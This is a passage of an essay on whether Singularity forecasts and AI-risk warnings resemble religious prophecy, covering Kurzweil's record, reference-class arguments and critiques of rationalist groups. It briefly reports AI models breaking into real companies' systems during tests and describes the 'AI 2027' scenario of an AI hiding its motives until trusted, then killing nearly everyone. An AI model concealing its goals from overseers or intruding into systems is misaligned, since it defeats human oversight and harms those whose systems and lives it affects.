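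In The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Kelly reports that Maes did not keep her data. When he charted all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100, which is weak support for a law about "most" predictions.

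Armstrong and Sotala (2012) ran a larger test in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Their database held 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date. In 55 cases they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, so they measured the gap between the predicted date and the expected death. If people put AI at the end of their lives, most gaps should be close to zero, but only twelve (22%) were within five years either way. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second check on a later version of the data. If forecasters were hoping for rescue, they should predict shorter waits as they get older, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, practically zero.

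These results count against wishful thinking as a general explanation of AI forecasts, but they do not quite test what Maes observed. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying. Uploading might, and AI Impacts allows that the law could still hold for uploading. Kelly's version of the law also requires only that the predicted date fall within the forecaster's lifetime, whereas Armstrong and Sotala tested whether it fell near the end.

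Armstrong and Sotala did find that about a third of the predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away, which is soon enough to matter but late enough that forecasters risk little embarrassment. They also reported that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which does not affect the lifespan test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the mistaken finding.

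Of Kurzweil's dates, only the one for longevity escape velocity, which would save him, fits the suspicion. He was born in 1948, so moving that date from 2024 to 2032 raised the age he must reach from 76 to 84, which is still within reach. He would be 97 in 2045, which is late for the Singularity to save him. His 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 was thirty years ahead, outside the comfortable window.

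### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil often cites his past successes. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports his own grades for 108 predictions about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999): 89 "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct", three partly correct, two ten years off and one "just wrong". Kurzweil's later essay *How My Predictions Are Faring* counts 147 predictions for the same year in the same book. Both the total and the percentage correct depend on how someone divides the text, because one paragraph may contain one prediction or several.

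Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used the book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated about 42% of its predictions for 2009 true or weakly true, and a slightly larger share false or weakly false. That is respectable for detailed forecasts made ten years ahead, but far below Kurzweil's own score. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged more than half of them plainly wrong.

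Some of the disagreement comes from vague wording. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *disappointment in the future* asked what would count as the "growing" Luddite movement Kurzweil had predicted, and noticed that his detailed claims did worse than his vague ones. The programmer Dan Luu compared futurists' records in *futurist predictions* and found that poor forecasters tend to apply one big idea to everything, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, and seldom examine their past errors seriously.

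A tally also gives every prediction the same weight. Kurzweil was wrong about many of the gadgets he predicted for 2019, but on machine intelligence, the forecast that matters most to his argument, he has done much better than his critics.

### The parts of the forecast in December 2026

AI has made Lanier's claim about software out of date. He wrote in 2000 that the dramatic scenarios required computers to become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers", and that, judging by the previous half-century, they would not. In an October 2026 securities filing covered by the news site Infobae, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

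There is also evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully retrace the estimate. But this is the kind of observation that Bringsjord and Bringsjord found missing, and expecting human-level AI around 2029 no longer requires faith.

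Kurzweil was also partly right about the method. Today's models are neural networks that learn from data, one of the self-organising techniques he named in 2001. But they did not come from reverse-engineering the brain, which he had called a critical source of knowledge. Lanier is still partly right too, because Anthropic's engineers direct and review what Claude writes, and people remain responsible for what they build with it.

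The evidence for radical life extension is much weaker. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports Kurzweil's suggestion that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They found that improvements in life expectancy had slowed overall, and judged that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine finds a way to slow ageing itself. Kurzweil expects medicine to do this, so past death rates can't refute him. But his 2032 date depends on a sharp break with the trend, and he usually argues from trends.

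Brain mapping is the closest thing to a measure of progress toward uploading. Researchers published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and in 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, some 700,000 times as many as the fly's, which is between nineteen and twenty doublings. From the worm to the fly, the size of the largest map doubled about every 4.3 years, and at that rate a human map would arrive after 2100. If the size doubled every year instead, a human map would arrive around 2044, a year before Kurzweil's predicted date for the Singularity.

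Two points are too few to establish a trend, as Lanier would say, and AI may well speed up the tracing. But the fly team worked from thin slices of a dead brain, and no comparable method exists for scanning a living person's brain from inside the capillaries. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what Rose thinks matters. In 2001 Kurzweil called it "conservative" to expect detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years, or by 2031.

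His best answer to all this is that machines more intelligent than we are will solve the remaining problems for us. Maes's colleagues reasoned the same way, according to Kelly, and expected the first superhuman AI to work out uploading immediately. How much progress in AI should raise our confidence in his other predictions depends on what is holding them back. AI could bring the dates forward a great deal if the shortage is of good ideas. The delay will be harder to remove if more experiments are needed, because finding out whether a treatment keeps people alive for an extra twenty years takes a long time, however clever its inventor. No measurement made so far is evidence for or against the prediction that the universe will wake up.

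## How the charge is extended to people who warn about AI risk

Many people who warn that AI could kill everyone have the same intellectual origins as those who are eager for advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the most pessimistic, was seventeen when he announced a web page about the Singularity to a mailing list in November 1996. His announcement, *Sites* (1996), gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later, defending himself in a thread called "Singularity-worship", he argued in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) that a mind able to question all its goals would discover the meaning of life, if there is one, and act on it. He concluded that superintelligences, minds far above the human level, would be ethical and "won't knock us off". He admitted that his earlier statements had sounded like pure faith, and asked whether this one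 was "sufficiently atheist for you".

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's own history, its first goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 it had turned most of its research to alignment, the problem of making such an AI share human values. Yudkowsky's blog posts grew into the online community LessWrong. The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013. It now says that human extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence, and wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment.

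Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002. He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too clever to go wrong. Then he looked back at his own early designs and saw what they would have done. He describes realising that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for going ahead. With its years of blindness and sudden insight, the story reads like a convert's testimony, but it is at least as much about losing a faith, because he gave up the belief that the future was in safe hands.

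### Heaven and hell as one belief

The AI-risk communities are the researchers, organisations and online groups who hold that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Critics who call them religious usually argue that hope and dread of AI are two sides of one belief. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016) that believers imagine building something "functionally identical with God", which they expect to be all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil. He added that they feel they must act at once and that they need money. Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint to the historian Nils Gilman, who reports it in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026). Kelly said that people who talk this way expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me."

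Gilman explains the pattern with an idea from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought that Marxists and fascists were trying to bring about the last judgement within human history. Gilman thinks AI executives are doing the same, whether they promise abundance or warn of extinction. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, argues in *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) that anxiety lies behind both hope and despair about AI, since people who hope for a transformed future are also worried about the present. She draws on fieldwork among transhumanists and groups focused on superintelligence.

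Singler does not mean this as an accusation. In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, an interview with Louis Brickell, she says that "religion" should not be a dirty word, and that people who refuse to apply it to themselves miss a chance for self-reflection. Her explanation is plausible, but people would also be anxious if they had discovered a real danger, so their anxiety can't show whether the danger is real.

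The philosopher Luciano Floridi intends the comparison to religion as an accusation. His essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), published in the magazine Aeon, describes a "Church of Singularitarians" and a rival "Church of AItheists", whose members deny that machines could ever think. A year earlier, his *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* listed the Singularitarians' three dogmas: that superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. Kurzweil is sure only of the first, so Floridi's description mainly fits people who worry about AI.

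Floridi called this church's view both irrefutable and "ludicrously implausible". He argued that it was implausible because nobody had any idea how to begin engineering true AI, exponential growth usually flattens out, and existing machines were "no cleverer than a toaster". These are factual reasons, which weakens his claim that the view is irrefutable. If evidence could count against the worriers in 2015, later evidence can also support them, and the toaster comparison in particular no longer holds for the AI of 2026.

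### Interests and ancestry

Other critics look at who gains from the fear. The investor Marc Andreessen called the AI-risk movement an apocalypse cult in a 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. The firm invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain if governments regulate them lightly. He divides the supporters of regulation into sincere "Baptists" and profiteering "Bootleggers", after the two groups that favoured Prohibition. He allows that the Baptists may be right and says that both groups' arguments should be considered on their merits, a standard that also applies to his own.

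The essayist Sam Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, directs the suspicion at optimists who sell the technology. He likens Elon Musk, who predicts that money won't matter in 2036, to a preacher who says the millennium is near and asks for tithes. The comparison seems fair for Musk, who has rockets and cars to sell, but it fits badly when someone gives up a job to warn about AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, reports that some people still took his warning for a publicity stunt.

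The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both camps to the same origins. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group seven overlapping movements under one acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build human-level AI. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, Sammons (2026) calls the bundle a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism".

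The claim of shared ancestry has a good deal of truth to it, as Yudkowsky's career shows. But the acronym covers both people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it, and they disagree about whether it will kill us. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) starts from a more specific similarity. Reviewing the book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, which include "[p]erfect health, immortality". Farrell compares such hopes with those of the Renaissance alchemists whom the emperor Rudolf II paid to search, unsuccessfully, for the Philosopher's Stone.

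### The record of failed prophecies

The best argument for the extended charge rests on the record of past predictions rather than on motives or ancestry. People have predicted imminent doom or paradise many times and have always been wrong, so the latest prediction is probably wrong too. Those earlier predictions serve as a reference class, the set of past cases with which we compare a new claim to judge how likely it is. A LessWrong contributor called taw made this argument in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), putting the success rate of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, at zero.

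Cegłowski explains why someone might trust this more than the AI arguments themselves. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and, after an hour, persuade you that a UFO is on its way. If you judge their argument by its content, which is the inside view, you should join them. If you take the outside view, you notice the robes and their remote compound and conclude that they are a cult, even if you can't find the mistake in their argument. Cegłowski suspects that very clever people are especially easy to convert, which goes further than Horgan's point that able people hold all sorts of faiths.

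Laplace's rule of succession shows how strong the argument could be. It estimates the chance of success on the next try as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of past successes and n the number of tries. After 98 failed prophecies and no successes, the estimate for the ninety-ninth is 1/100. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Someone who starts from one in a hundred would need strong evidence to reach that range.

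Yudkowsky replied to taw in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted that past cases are a good guide when the new one closely resembles them. Students, for example, can better estimate how long their work will take if they remember how late they were last time. But when the cases differ in important ways, he argued, each side can pick a class of past cases that suits it. Superintelligence can be grouped with the Second Coming, with the industrial revolution, or with species that met a cleverer competitor. Calling one of these groupings the outside view and stopping there ends the conversation without settling anything.

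This reply creates a problem for Yudkowsky, because every sect also thinks its own case is special. So it helps to test the argument on a warning that turned out to be right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Anyone who classed this as just another prediction of doom would have given it almost no chance of being right. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Because they acted, the worst damage never happened, and someone tallying predictions carelessly could even count the warning as a failure.

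Unlike the preachers, Molina and Rowland had a chemical mechanism that other people could test. A more useful reference class would therefore consist of warnings backed by similar kinds of evidence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers in this way. It suggests that religious stories may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to rate the risk from AI too high relative to climate change, which is a milder and more believable criticism than saying he invented the danger.

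The tally is also biased against predictions of human extinction. Nobody would survive to record a correct one, so every recorded prediction would be a failure, however dangerous the world was. This bias does not explain the failed predictions of paradise or of Christ's return, because people would have noticed if those had come true.

Cegłowski's opening example weakens the case for the outside view. Before the first atomic test, somebody asked whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The idea sounded mad, but the physicists at Los Alamos calculated the risk instead of dismissing it, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood the laws involved fairly well. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for superintelligence, which is a reason to distrust confident reassurance as much as confident prophecy.

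The reference class works best as a starting point. If you start with a 1% chance that the danger is real, then find evidence that is ten times more likely if it is real than if it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 9%. In 2026 AI developers themselves disclosed harmful behaviour by their systems. Anthropic, for example, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. How much this should change anyone's estimate depends on how likely such break-ins would be if the problem were fixable, and people disagree about that.

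### The two doctrines side by side

Kurzweil's account gives people little control over the future, and in Revelation the end comes because God has decided on it. But MIRI thinks people can prevent the catastrophe, and in 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement to prevent it. The closer biblical parallel to MIRI's warning is Jonah, who told Nineveh that it would fall in forty days. The city repented and God spared it. People inside the AI companies are more fatalistic. According to Gilman, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that the companies keep building because of competitive pressure, even though the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed.

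The likeness to Kurzweil is strongest on salvation, but even there it holds only partly. As Farrell tells it, Yudkowsky and his peers expect a "glorious transhumanist future" if we get AI right and extinction if we get it wrong. This is Kelly's heaven or hell with nothing in between. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, John Horgan asked Yudkowsky about immortality. Yudkowsky answered that the literal kind "seems hard", since the universe itself may not last. He wants to live one more day, and expects to want the same tomorrow. So he shares much of Kurzweil's hope, but he called it false to tell people that we are on course for wonderful times by default.

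Believing the warning about AI doesn't save anyone, whereas faith saves believers at the Rapture. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two of Geraci's four elements, the new world and the transformed bodies, appear only if things go well, so the fear is hard to explain as wishful thinking. A man who hopes that superintelligence will give him a very long life, but campaigns to stop people building it, is arguing against his own hope. The belief may still flatter him by making him one of the few who can save the world. Yudkowsky saw this temptation in 2002, when he decided that it would be "too prideful" to say that he had almost destroyed the world.

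The comparison with religion is more complicated when it comes to dates. Yudkowsky told Horgan that nobody can time AI with Moore's law and that no graph shows how far away self-improving AI is. Kelly's remark that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before lift-off is therefore a better objection to Kurzweil than to Yudkowsky. But Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project whose month-by-month account reads like prophecy. In one of its endings, an AI that seems safe cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

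Pinker jokes that 2027 is six weeks away, but 2027 was only the single most likely year in the AI Futures Project's forecast, and the median dates were later. Preachers usually postpone a failed date, whereas the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved its dates for AI that can replace the best human researchers much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

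Giving a probability is more honest than giving a date, but a probability is harder to refute. According to Gilman, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction this decade above 10%. Suppose one person puts the odds at exactly 10% and another at zero. If humanity survives to 2031, that barely helps us choose between them, because the first person thought survival was 90% likely and the second thought it was certain.

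The warnings therefore have to face earlier tests. Yudkowsky named some, so Floridi was wrong to call the view irrefutable. Yudkowsky told Horgan that MIRI's work would prove unnecessary if AI never improved itself explosively, if methods for controlling weak systems also worked on strong ones, or if every sufficiently advanced mind turned out to be good. He had believed the last of these in 1996. He also argued that if human intelligence were near the limit, extra effort on chess programs should have brought smaller and smaller gains once they passed the human level, and it didn't.

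But warnings about AI are weaker when they assume that an AI can hide its motives. In "AI 2027", for example, the AI behaves well until people think they have solved alignment. If bad behaviour is taken as evidence that AI is dangerous and good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding something, no behaviour can be reassuring. Someone who fears hidden motives needs to say in advance what else would change their mind, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

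### Do the groups behave like sects?

Whether people in the AI-risk communities live like members of a sect is a separate question, and the evidence that they do is stronger than it was for Kurzweil's readers. Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong, interviewed other members for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs and linked the most notorious, the Zizians, to six violent deaths. In Brennan's account, Yudkowsky seems in his writings to promise readers an art of better thinking and a place among the few who shape humanity's future. Some people who join the community wanting this find a leader who offers to provide it.

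That is serious, and it comes from someone who doesn't want to discredit the community. But it concerns a few small groups within a much larger movement, and the Zizians had turned against MIRI years before the killings. The wider communities also don't follow one teacher on the main question. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome, while Alexander thinks humanity will more likely survive.

Coxon's resignation gives a limited view inside the AI companies. Sects tend to shun people who leave, but Hubinger and Marks publicly backed him while still working at Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Coxon left over his employers' conduct and kept his belief about AI risk. It doesn't show how colleagues would treat someone who had lost that belief. He also said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and admit them in private, which could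 fit either a sect with secret teachings or an ordinary company managing its publicity.

None of this is evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that there is plenty to say about Yudkowsky as a person, but argues that it isn't worth much time when the subject is mass extinction. Horgan, who had described the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, asked Yudkowsky about that description, and Yudkowsky answered more bluntly: "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people."

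Sect-like behaviour does matter when the evidence is what insiders believe. If a hundred people became afraid because of the same blog posts, their agreement adds little to the first person's opinion, and an outsider should give less weight to Coxon's report that the people building AI are afraid. This problem doesn't apply to a log of what a model did during a test, because people who have never read Yudkowsky can check it.
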